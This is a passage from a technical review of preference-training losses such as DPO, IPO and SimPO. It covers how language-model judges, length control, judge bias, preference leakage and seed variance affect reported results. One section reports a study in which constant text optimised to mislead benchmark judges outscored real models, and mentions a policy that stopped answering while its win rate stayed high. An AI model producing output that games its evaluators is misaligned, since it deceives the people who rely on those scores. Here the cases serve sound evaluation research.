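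RainbowPO's advantage over SimPO also depends on training length. The two were level at about 48% after one pass, but RainbowPO led by 3.3 points after three. Zhao and colleagues suggest that gaining from repeated passes could be especially valuable when preference data are scarce. This is plausible, but they trained on the whole set of UltraFeedback prompts, not on a few hundred pairs. For each prompt, a reward model chose the best and worst of five responses.

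### From plentiful labels to scarce ones

These comparisons give good reason to doubt that a new loss will beat a well-tuned DPO by much, but mostly when labels are plentiful. Gorbatovski and colleagues used about 53,000 to 73,000 preference pairs per task. IPO's finite target is meant to prevent overfitting to a few uncertain labels, but one pass over 61,135 pairs gives DPO little opportunity to overfit. The tie between IPO and DPO in that setting therefore doesn't rule out a clear advantage for IPO on 611 pairs repeated many times.

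The models also limit the conclusions, since they had at most 14 billion parameters, came out in 2023 and 2024, and are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Apart from Spangher and colleagues' online training, the experiments used fixed sets of responses. Gorbatovski and colleagues warn that their explanation may not apply to online training. The gap between their two groups of losses changed as model size rose from 3 to 8 billion parameters, so it could change again in much larger models.

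Saeidi and colleagues' study of DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO seems to be the only comparison of several losses under one protocol that also varies the number of preference labels. KTO had the highest MT-Bench scores, but they fixed β instead of tuning it for each loss, used one model and reported single runs, so the ranking may reflect which loss happened to suit the setting. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) also varies the amount of data, but compares only DPO with its own method. DPO satisfied between 80.3% and 80.9% of the constraints in a set of instructions whether it had 5,000, 15,000 or 20,000 pairs, but even 5,000 is eight times as many as SSPO had in its 1% setting.

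Repeating Saeidi and colleagues' experiment with better tuning would take fewer than the original 651 GPU-days. One pass over 611 pairs takes about 1% of the training computation of one pass over 61,135, so most of the computation would go to generating and judging responses. Experimenters could therefore search β and the learning rate again at each label count, which matters because the best settings for 61,135 pairs may be poor for 611.

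## Win rates from language-model judges, and checks against people and tasks

Most margins in the preceding comparisons are differences between scores from a language-model judge. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that judging one model this way costs about 10 to 20 dollars. At that price, experimenters can score every policy in a large study, which they could rarely afford to do with human judges. But part of a judged margin may be due to chance, and part may come from the judge's preferences that people don't share.

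### Three benchmarks and their scores

| Benchmark | Prompts | Compared with | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo's response | GPT-4 Turbo | average probability that the policy's response is better |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4's response | GPT-4 Turbo | weighted win rate |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 500 | o3-mini's response | Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4.1 | weighted win rate |
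| MT-Bench | 80, with two turns each | nothing | GPT-4 | average grade out of 10 |

AlpacaEval 2 uses fairly simple English instructions, typical of what users typed into an early chatbot demo. A raw score of 17% means that, on average, the judge assigned a 17% probability to the policy's response being better than GPT-4 Turbo's.

Li and colleagues built Arena-Hard from 200,000 prompts on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models and vote for the better response. They kept prompts that GPT-4 Turbo rated as demanding, for example because they were specific and required expertise. The judge first writes its own answer, then gives one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. It judges each of the 500 pairs of responses in both orders, giving 1,000 verdicts per model. A strong preference counts as three wins for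 the preferred response, so the score isn't the share of prompts won. For example, a policy scores 50% if it narrowly wins six prompts and badly loses two.

MT-Bench has ten questions in each of eight categories, such as writing, mathematics and coding. The judge sees one model's conversation and grades each of its two turns, so the score is an average of 160 grades. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), who created MT-Bench, warn in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that such grades may shift more than pairwise comparisons do when the judge model changes. MT-Bench scores may therefore not be comparable between papers that used different versions of GPT-4 as the judge.

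### How length control works

The length-controlled win rate estimates what AlpacaEval 2's judge would have preferred if both responses to each prompt had been equally long. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. With a fixed baseline, the predicted probability that the policy wins prompt $x$ is

$$\sigma\Big(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\frac{\Delta_x}{s} + \psi\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

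θ is the policy's general strength against the baseline, $\Delta_x$ is how much longer its response is than the baseline's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of these length differences. The tanh function levels off, so extra length matters less as the difference grows. The last term accounts for the prompt's difficulty $\gamma_x$, which Dubois and colleagues estimate from many models together. They fit the other coefficients separately for each policy, then set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all prompts.

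Suppose θ is −1.5, φ is 1 and difficulty has no effect. When the responses are equally long, the policy wins with probability σ(−1.5), or 18%. When its response is one standard deviation longer, tanh(1) adds 0.76 and the probability rises to 32%. When it is one standard deviation shorter, the probability is 9%. Two policies with the same length-controlled win rate of 18% could thus have raw win rates near 32% and 9% if the first writes long responses to most prompts and the second writes short ones.

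In Kim and colleagues' SPA experiments, the correction raised the SFT model's score and lowered SPA's. The baseline's responses average 2,049 characters, more than twice the SFT model's average but less than SPA's.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to be concise or detailed. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own standard responses ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Length still affects the corrected rate. The length-controlled rate of a June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose from 21.6% when it was asked to be concise to 33.8% when it was asked to be detailed, and *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that one policy's length-controlled score varied from 23% to 29% with the length requested.

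Some of that variation may be deserved, because a more detailed answer can be a better one. The regression can't distinguish useful detail from padding. It also has to extrapolate for a policy like the SFT model above, whose responses are rarely as long as the baseline's. Length control can even raise the win rate of very short responses. When Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's responses to a few characters, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced the latter to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. Papers should therefore report both win rates and the average response length.

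### Chance error in a single score

A policy would get a different win rate on another 805 prompts of the same kind. If each verdict is simply a win or a loss, the standard error of a win rate $p$ on $n$ prompts is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.17\times0.83}{805}} \approx 0.013$$

or 1.3 points at 17%, which gives a 95% interval from about 14.4% to 19.6%. On the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, a score near 50% would have a standard error of 2.2 points by the same formula. AlpacaEval 2's verdicts are probabilities, which vary less than wins and losses, so its true error is somewhat smaller. That may be part of the reason why Gorbatovski and colleagues' standard errors were only about 0.8 points. The formula covers only the choice of prompts and only one policy, so it doesn't give the error of a difference between two trained models.

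A language-model judge's verdicts can also vary by chance. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 judge the same Arena-Hard responses from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini three times, with the same instructions and a temperature of zero. The scores for GPT-4.1 mini were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, but an average of 21.2% of prompts changed between a win, a tie and a loss from one run to another. These changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. Close calls changed most often, with 43% of tied prompts changing compared with about 5% of those with the largest margins.

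A score can therefore stay stable while individual verdicts change, which matters more when a judge supplies training labels. At the same rate, judging 611 pairs a second time would change about 130 verdicts, or fewer if the two responses in each pair differed more in quality.

#### Small differences on MT-Bench

SPA led SSPO by 0.1 on MT-Bench, which is 16 grade points spread over 160 turns. GPT-4 could produce that difference by grading two wrong answers 10 instead of 2. Such mistakes are plausible, because Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 with its default instructions accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials. If we assume that a policy's average grade per question has a standard deviation of 2 points across the 80 questions, the standard error of its score is 2/√80, or about 0.22, which is more than twice SPA's lead.

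Li and colleagues tested how well each benchmark distinguishes models by counting the pairs, among 20 leading models of early 2024, whose 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. The share of such pairs was 87.4% for Arena-Hard, 83.2% for length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 22.6% for MT-Bench. MT-Bench's ranking still correlated at about 0.9 with Chatbot Arena's, so a high correlation across many models doesn't mean that a benchmark can separate two similar ones. Two DPO variants trained from the same starting model usually differ far less than these 20 models did.

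### Order, length and style

More prompts reduce chance error but not a judge's systematic errors, such as a preference for whichever response comes first. Zheng and colleagues gave judges two very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 was consistent in 65% of cases and favoured the first answer in 30%, while Claude-v1 was consistent in only 24%. These judges are long outdated and the test was hard, but experimenters still need to account for order. Arena-Hard runs each comparison in both orders. AlpacaEval 2 randomises the order, which stops the bias from favouring either model but adds noise and pulls win rates towards 50%.

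Length affects language-model judges even when the extra text adds no information. Zheng and colleagues lengthened 23 answers by repeating their lists in different words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the longer version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4.

Formatting also affects scores. Li and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B for more detailed answers, and its Arena-Hard score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. To control for style, they then added length, headings, bold text and lists to the model that computes the scores, much as AlpacaEval does for length. With this correction, the detailed version scored 39.8 and the ordinary one 41.7. A version asked to use more formatting had scored about the same as the ordinary one before the correction, but it fell to 34.9 afterwards, so style control can evidently penalise a style as well as neutralise it.

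The judge's instructions also affect the score. When Yorke asked GPT-4.1 for a verdict without its reasoning and dropped several other instructions, ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts and the score fell by 4.1 points. This set-up was also much more repeatable, with only 5.6% of outcomes changing between runs, though that doesn't necessarily make it more accurate.

#### Circular verdicts

A judge can also contradict itself, for example by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures both unstable verdicts on single pairs and sets of verdicts that fit no ranking. Judges did badly on comparisons between similar responses, though more reasoning and explicit criteria helped. Judges with more of these faults tended to produce wider confidence intervals on Arena-Hard.

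AlpacaEval 2 can't produce circular rankings, because it compares every policy with the same opponent, GPT-4 Turbo. But two policies' scores against that opponent don't determine which one the judge would prefer in a direct comparison. SSPO scores 26.7% and DPO plus SFT scores 26.5%, and either could win. Both also lose to GPT-4 Turbo on most prompts, and those losses provide little information about which policy is better. Comparing the two policies' responses with each other would test this more directly.

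### When the labeller and the judge are related

Zheng and colleagues found signs that judges favour their own responses. Compared with human raters, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher and Claude-v1 about 25% higher, but the data were too limited to confirm this bias. In preference training, the more important concern is whether a judge also favours a policy that learned from it or from a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this effect preference leakage.

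They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and trained a separate "student" model on each set of answers. Each of the three models then judged the students against one another on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$. The leakage score for two models is

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{W_{ii}-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_j}{A_j}\Big), \qquad A_i=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}, \quad A_j=\frac{W_{jj}+W_{ji}}{2}$$

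If each judge gives its own student 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%. With Mistral-7B students, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as the data sources, the average scores were:

| Training | Judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on a model's responses | the same model | 23.6% |
| SFT on a model's responses | a model from the same series | 8.9% |
| SFT on a model's responses | an older series from the same company | 2.8% |
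| DPO on a model's preference labels | the same model | 5.2% |

DPO showed much less leakage than SFT, probably because a preference label conveys less of a model's style than a full response does. A score of 5.2% still matters. It means that two equally good students would each get a win rate of about 53% from their related judge and 47% from the other, and most of the margins between well-tuned losses were smaller than that. The SFT students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, however, showed almost no leakage.

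Style explains part of the leakage. When another model rewrote the responses to remove their style or formatting, the leakage between GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to between 9% and 10%. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' responses, so asking a judge to identify a response's source won't detect the problem. Leakage was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

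#### GPT-4 labels and a GPT-4 judge

UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, and AlpacaEval 2's judge is GPT-4 Turbo. Suppose a judge scores a response as $q + t$, where $q$ reflects what people value and $t$ reflects the judge's own bias. Training on that judge's labels raises both parts, and testing with the same judge counts both as improvement. An unrelated judge would count $q$ and only the part of $t$ that it shares.

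Comparisons between DPO and a new method usually train both policies on the same labels, so some of the bias cancels. Some remains if one method learns the labels more thoroughly, because that method would learn more of GPT-4's preferences as well as more of what people want, and the win rate can't separate the two. A method for scarce labels is especially likely to benefit from this bias because it is meant to learn more from each label.

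Extra training text can cause the same problem. ChatGPT generated the UltraChat responses that SSPO and its DPO-plus-SFT control used, and leakage was strongest after SFT. The low score for an older series suggests that the effect here is small, but this could be tested with a judge from another company. RainbowPO's later changes, for instance, helped much less when Llama was the judge than when GPT-4 Turbo was.

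Combining judges may also help. In the Arena-Hard paper, rankings from GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro together had a correlation of 0.965 with Chatbot Arena's, compared with 0.932 for GPT-4 Turbo alone and 0.952 for Gemini alone. Part of the gain over GPT-4 Turbo therefore came from adding a better judge.

### High scores without answers

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, showed how far a judged score can depart from quality. They built a "null model" that returns the same text whatever the prompt. Text that merely praised itself won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. But a text that they optimised to mislead the judge, without using the benchmark's prompts, did as well as the best real models or better:

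| Benchmark | Constant text | Best verified model, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 83.0 | 82.6 |
| MT-Bench | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The raw AlpacaEval 2 score was 76.9%, so length control added almost ten points to a text that answered nothing.

This was a deliberate attack, and ordinary DPO training is very unlikely to find such a text. Training can still push a policy towards whatever a judge overrates, as it did when Oh and colleagues' policy stopped answering while its win rate stayed high. Anyone who read 20 responses would notice either failure, so a paper that reports win rates should also publish some of the responses.

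### Measures that need no judge

Accuracy on held-out pairs is the least demanding alternative because it requires no new responses and no judge. For DPO, it is the share of unseen preference pairs in which the chosen response has the larger log-ratio. It measures how a policy ranks other models' responses rather than how well it writes its own, and mistakes in the labels distort it. Testing on human-labelled pairs can show whether a model trained on AI labels agrees with people. When Cui and colleagues trained a reward model only on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 scores, it predicted human choices in four other datasets with an average accuracy of 66.8%.

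Tasks with checkable answers can be scored without relying on a judge's taste, and they matter most where judges are weakest. On *JudgeBench* (2024), GPT-4o with Arena-Hard's instructions picked the better of two responses to difficult questions 57% of the time, barely above chance. Current models are much stronger, but the answer to a mathematics problem can be checked without a judge. Such tasks don't measure most of what preference labels are about, such as tone, clarity and whether an answer meets the user's needs. Automatic checks can also be wrong. In October 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reported that simple rules for detecting agents' failed commands had counted some correct tests as failures, and that a language-model judge had replaced those rules.

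General capability tests are better at detecting damage than improvement. When Cui and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model with PPO, its average win rate on three judged benchmarks rose from 52.9% to 69.7%, but its average score on 11 question-answering and reasoning tests rose only from 63.3% to 64.3%.

Zheng and colleagues saw a similar contrast with very little data. When they fine-tuned the base model LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 conversations, its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Much of the MT-Bench gain was real for users, because the base model had never learned to hold a conversation. But the result also shows how quickly a small dataset can teach a model the style that a judge rewards, and a few hundred preference pairs could have a similar but smaller effect.

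### Human raters

Human ratings come closest to measuring what preference training aims to improve. But human raters are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. They may also favour longer answers and can miss errors in answers that need expert knowledge. A common defence of language-model judges is that they agree with people about as often as people agree with each other.

| Study | Judge | Agreement with people | Agreement between people |
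|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, 2023, first turns, ties included | GPT-4 | 66% | 63% |
| The same, ties excluded | GPT-4 | 85% | 81% |
| Cui and colleagues, 2024, ties included | GPT-4 | 59.7% | about 55% to 58% |
| The same, against the majority of three people | GPT-4 | 68.6% | – |

The 2023 and 2024 figures are out of date, since nobody would choose that version of GPT-4 as a judge today. For 2025, Wizwand's *LLM as a Judge on Chatbot Arena (test)*, a collection of published results, lists accuracies in predicting users' votes of 68.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 63.2% for the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because the response pairs differ and the treatment of ties may too. Much of the remaining disagreement may come from differences between users, which no judge could predict from the two responses alone.

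Yorke's 2026 figures measure how well judges agree with one another, not with people. They use Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Repeated runs of GPT-4.1 had a κ of 0.76, but GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with one another only at 0.44 to 0.55. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini as the judge changed the outcome on 38% of prompts but moved the overall score by only 0.2 points. Replacing it with Claude lowered the score by 4.0 points.

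High average agreement is also less reassuring when the policies are similar. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 agreed with people on nearly 100% of comparisons between very unequal models but only about 70% of those between closely matched ones, even with ties excluded. Comparisons of DPO with one of its variants usually involve closely matched models.

Averaging across benchmarks can hide disagreement between GPT-4 and human judges. Cui and colleagues compared their PPO-trained model with others on 266 prompts, and its average win rate was 64.3% when people judged and 67.3% when GPT-4 did. But GPT-4's win rate was 11 points lower than the human rate on Evol-Instruct and 15 points higher on UltraChat. In a paper that used only one of these two benchmarks, GPT-4 would have been a much less accurate judge than the average suggests.

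### Which benchmarks are still informative

As of late 2026, MT-Bench is useful mainly for interpreting results in older papers. GPT-4 scored 8.99 out of 10 on it in 2023, which left little room for better models to score higher, and even then the benchmark separated similar models poorly.

AlpacaEval 2 also has an old baseline and judge, so it can't rank current leading models. It can still measure the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models used in much of this literature, because they usually lose to its baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. It is mainly useful for comparing new results with earlier ones. Adding a second judge from another company would make new results more convincing.

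Arena-Hard v2.0 replaced the original prompts and baseline with harder ones, and it can still distinguish mid-sized models. GPT-4.1 mini scores close to 50 on it. But small differences in rank mean little. GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models in Yorke's three identical runs.

Live human votes have largely replaced fixed prompt lists for evaluating the strongest models. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, was still adding current models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026, and it has separate leaderboards for search, coding and agents. Its users' prompts now have to be harder to be informative. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) describes an expert leaderboard that uses only the most difficult 5.5% of prompts, whereas the older "Hard" category includes about a third. Live voting is little help to a team comparing 20 small policies, because each policy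 would need many votes. It is more practical for such a team to use direct comparisons by two unrelated judges, a few checkable tasks and a small human sample.

### Correcting a win rate with human labels

A small human sample can also be used to correct a judged win rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula from 1978 for imperfect screening tests. People and the judge both compare the policy's response with the baseline's on a sample of prompts. Let $q_1$ be the judge's accuracy on pairs where people prefer the policy, and $q_0$ its accuracy on pairs where they prefer the baseline. If the judge's win rate on the whole benchmark is $\hat p$, the corrected one is

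$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$, a judged win rate of 50% becomes 33% after correction. The judge gave the policy too many wins because it often picked the policy's response when the baseline's was better.

The correction can require many human labels. Lee and colleagues give an example where about 200 labels narrow the confidence interval to less than 10 points, but the corrected score there is zero, so the interval can extend in only one direction. For the 33% above, their variance formula gives about ±12 points with 805 prompts and 200 labels divided equally between the two kinds of pair. A random sample of 200 human verdicts, without the judge, would give ±6.5 points. Even if the judge were right 90% of the time on both kinds of pair, the corrected interval would be about ±7 points. The correction is more precise than human labels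 alone only with an accurate judge and many more prompts.

A simpler method, a form of prediction-powered inference, adds the average difference between human and judge verdicts in the sample to the judge's overall win rate. Lee and colleagues show that such methods can be biased when the sample differs from the benchmark. A team can avoid this bias by drawing its sample at random from the benchmark's prompts. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, instead use disagreement between evaluators to choose comparisons for people to label. This is a good way to find mistakes, but accuracy measured on the chosen pairs would understate the judge's accuracy on ordinary ones.

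If the judge errs at the same rates on two policies, its errors shrink the measured lead of one over the other. With the accuracies above, a true lead of 10 points appears as 6. If the error rates differ, they can create a false lead. Suppose people prefer each policy to the baseline 40% of the time, and $q_1$ is 0.9 for both, but $q_0$ is 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other, whose style the judge favors. The judge then gives them win rates of 48% and 54%. Correcting both with the average $q_0$ of 0.75 widens the false lead from 6 points to about 9.

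*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies such differences between models as the main risk of using one correction for all of them, and warns that small human samples can make corrected scores unstable. Collecting a separate human sample for each policy solves the first problem but takes twice as many labels. A team that can collect 200 human verdicts may do better to show people the two policies' responses side by side, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points without a language-model judge.

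## Repeated training runs

The standard error of a win rate reflects only the choice of prompts for one trained policy. But a claim to beat DPO is about a training method, and training again with the same method would produce a slightly different policy. The random seed usually determines the order of the data, any randomly initialised weights, and which parts of the network dropout switches off during training. Repeating a run with a new seed but the same data and settings shows how much the score varies for these reasons alone.

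Suppose methods A and B each have $n$ runs, with standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$ between runs. The standard error of the difference between their average scores is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2+s_B^2}{n}}$$

With one run per method, nobody can estimate either standard deviation, however many prompts the benchmark has. If the standard deviation is 2 points, two runs of the same method will differ by at least 4 points about 16% of the time.

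Feng and Yang scored each of their sonnet models with 20 seeds, but these seeds changed only how the finished model sampled its text, not how the model was trained. On their second task, recognising paraphrased questions, they trained each setting once, and they rightly call differences of up to 0.6 points descriptive. Kim and colleagues' three draws of 2,000 labels change more than a new seed does, because each draw contains different pairs. With few labels, the choice of pairs may well cause more variation than the seed.

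### Failed runs on small datasets

Researchers ran into this problem before DPO existed, when fine-tuning BERT, a 2018 language model, to classify text. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned it 2,100 times across four tasks in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), changing only two random seeds. One seed determined the initial weights of the final layer, which holds 0.0006% of the parameters, and the other determined the order of the training data.

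| Task | Training examples | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence imply another?) | 2,500 | 6.9 points |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 3,700 | 6.1 points |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 8,600 | 10.1 points |
| SST (is a film review positive?) | 67,000 | 0.3 points |

The two seeds contributed about equally. On the three small datasets, some runs did only about as well as always giving the most common answer. An average and a standard deviation describe such results poorly, since most runs either work or fail completely. Oh and colleagues' collapsed DPO policies showed a similar pattern.

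The best BERT run on RTE reached 77.3%, while two earlier papers had reported about 70% for the same model. Part of the gain is probably luck on the 277 validation examples, but the gap shows how much a paper could raise a new method's score by reporting its best seed.

In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) tested whether small datasets caused the failures by cutting three datasets to 1,000 examples and training with 25 seeds on each. Many more runs failed with the usual three passes through the data. When they trained for as many updates as on the full dataset, the variation returned almost to its original level and only one run failed, which suggests that most of the additional failures came from too few updates. The average score was still lower because the model had less data to learn from.

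Three passes over 1,000 examples in batches of 16 give only about 190 updates, compared with about 1,600 on the whole of CoLA. In the failed runs, almost no gradient reached the lower layers, and the training loss stayed near log 2, the loss from guessing between two answers. Training for more updates or making the early updates smaller mostly fixed this. Even then, runs with nearly the same training loss could differ noticeably on new examples.

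The results don't transfer directly to DPO. Fine-tuning BERT meant training a randomly initialized final layer, whereas DPO starts from a model that already works, so a failed DPO run may leave the model much as it started. The SSPO paper's DPO baseline received about ten updates, so its scores might be very similar with every seed. The standard deviation would then be small because training had done little, and it wouldn't show that the method was reliable.

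Newer work confirms that the variation depends heavily on the task. With five seeds, *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) found a standard deviation of about 4.3 points on RTE (a variance of 18.2), but only about 0.3 points on QQP, a much larger dataset. No seed, including the popular 42, was consistently best.

### Recent measurements for DPO

Melikidze and colleagues give some of the most detailed measurements for preference training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on all of UltraFeedback, using five seeds for each loss. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, in points, and the standard deviation across seeds.

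| Loss | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.8 ± 0.6 | 3.5 ± 0.3 |
| SimPO | 27.3 ± 3.6 | 9.5 ± 1.5 |
| IPO | 30.4 ± 3.6 | 10.6 ± 1.1 |

With a standard deviation of 3.6 points between runs, single runs of two equally good losses would differ by 7 points or more about one time in six. Many published margins on AlpacaEval 2 are smaller than 7 points.

In this set-up, DPO seems to be more repeatable than the other two losses. Its smaller variation probably doesn't just reflect how little it changed the model. When Melikidze and colleagues trained with DPO on pairs that their two gap rules had selected, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 23 to 25 points and the standard deviation was only 0.7 to 1.2.

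*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points over three seeds for both DPO and a new variant, CU-DPO. The variant leads by 3.9 to 4.6 points, far more than variation between seeds could explain. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, with a 95% interval from about half the estimate to six times it, but the lead is large enough to allow for this uncertainty. However, repeated runs can't correct an unequal comparison. If the baseline has a bad learning rate, running five seeds only gives a more precise estimate of its disadvantage.

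Pairing runs by seed can make a comparison more precise. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), the task is to train a model to put its internal activations into words. The experimenters trained Qwen3-4B with five seeds and subtracted each seed's SFT score from its DPO score. The gain was 0.089 on one measure, with a standard deviation of 0.010. Subtracting within each seed helps because the two stages share some of their luck. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the paired scores, the variance of the difference is

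$$s_A^2+s_B^2-2\rho\, s_A s_B$$

If two methods' scores have equal standard deviations across runs and a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of their difference is less than half what it would be if the scores were uncorrelated. Using the same seed number for both methods doesn't guarantee any correlation, though. The runs have to share something that affects the score, such as the SFT model or the order of the data.

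Experimenters can also measure variation without a benchmark. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, take $M$ held-out preference pairs and calculate $G$, the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. For two policies, they then average the absolute change:

$$d = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big|G^{(j)}-G'^{(j)}\big|$$

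The "retraining floor" is their name for the average of $d$ between runs that differ only in their seed. They used it to judge whether the order of nine UltraFeedback sources mattered in IPO training. In every case they tested, changing the order moved the policy by no more than twice the floor, although an effect of that size would not be negligible. The measure can detect changes that cancel out in a win rate, but it doesn't show whether the responses improved.

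A standard deviation taken from another experiment may be badly wrong. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) covers three models and five ways of training them, with three seeds each. The typical standard deviation of its main score ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, a factor of six, even though all the runs concerned one political attribute.

None of these studies retrains DPO with several seeds on a few hundred human-labelled pairs. The closest measurement comes from a study designed to compare losses on mathematics problems.

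### Twenty losses with five seeds each

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (March 2026), Xiaoyi Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model using DPO and 19 other losses, with five seeds per loss, for a total of 100 runs. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The score was accuracy on 1,319 test problems.

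The training set has 7,473 problems, but each run made three passes of only 400 micro-batches each. If a micro-batch holds one pair, as the listed batch settings imply, a run used at most 1,200 different pairs and made 150 updates. Changing the order of the data would then also change which pairs a run used. This makes the experiment more relevant to scarce labels than its design suggests, although the labels didn't come from people.

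Li used Welch's t-test to compare every loss with DPO. The test divides the difference between two averages by the standard error given earlier and allows the two methods to have different standard deviations. A small p-value means that a difference this large would be unlikely if the true averages were equal.

Nineteen tests offer nineteen chances of a false alarm. If no loss really differed from DPO and the tests were independent, at least one would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 with a probability of

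$$1-0.95^{19} \approx 62\%$$

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/19, or about 0.0026. This keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less, even when the tests are related, as they are here because they all use the same five DPO runs. It also makes real differences harder to detect.

| Loss | Accuracy | Difference from DPO | p-value |
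|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 ± 0.6% | +4.12 points | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 ± 1.8% | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 ± 0.8% | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5 ± 2.1% | +0.71 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8 ± 2.3% | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 ± 5.1% | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 ± 2.1% | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

No loss beat DPO by a statistically significant margin. ORPO came closest, but its p-value was above the corrected threshold. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was worse. Li concludes that changing the loss makes a difference of about 1 point and that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO.

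#### What five seeds can detect

That conclusion depends on statistical power, the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size. Li reports 80% power for a difference of 1 point, or 0.8 standard deviations. That can't be right, because with five runs per loss, 80% power requires a difference of about 2.0 standard deviations at the 0.05 level and about 3.4 at the corrected level.

The median standard deviation among the 20 losses is 2.2 points, so these figures correspond to about 4.4 and 7.5 points. The tests would have detected a difference of 0.8 standard deviations only about 20% of the time at the 0.05 level and about 2% of the time after the correction. Detecting it 80% of the time would take 26 runs per loss, even without the correction. A one-point difference equals 0.8 standard deviations only if the standard deviation is 1.25 points, well below that of most of the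 losses.

AlphaPO scored 8 points below DPO, but the difference was not significant because AlphaPO's runs varied so much. For ORPO's lead over DPO, the ordinary 95% interval is about 1.3 to 6.9 points. An interval that matches the corrected threshold extends from about 2 points worse than DPO to 10 points better. Neither interval is evidence that ORPO and DPO are practically equal.

In a smaller set of runs in the same paper, Li later retrained five methods with three seeds each, after fixing a software fault. IPO scored between 52.0% and 52.5%, and DPO between 48.2% and 49.6%. Li reports no test of this difference, but Welch's test on the listed scores gives a p-value of about 0.01. Together with IPO's lead of 2.6 points in the larger comparison, this is reasonable evidence that IPO was somewhat better in this setting, though more seeds would be needed to rely on this result.

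A gain of 10 points or more from any of these losses would probably have shown up in the experiment, at least for the losses whose scores didn't vary wildly. The results therefore count against claims that a new loss produces gains that large, but they can't rule out gains of 2 to 5 points, which many papers report.

#### SimPO at an unusual setting

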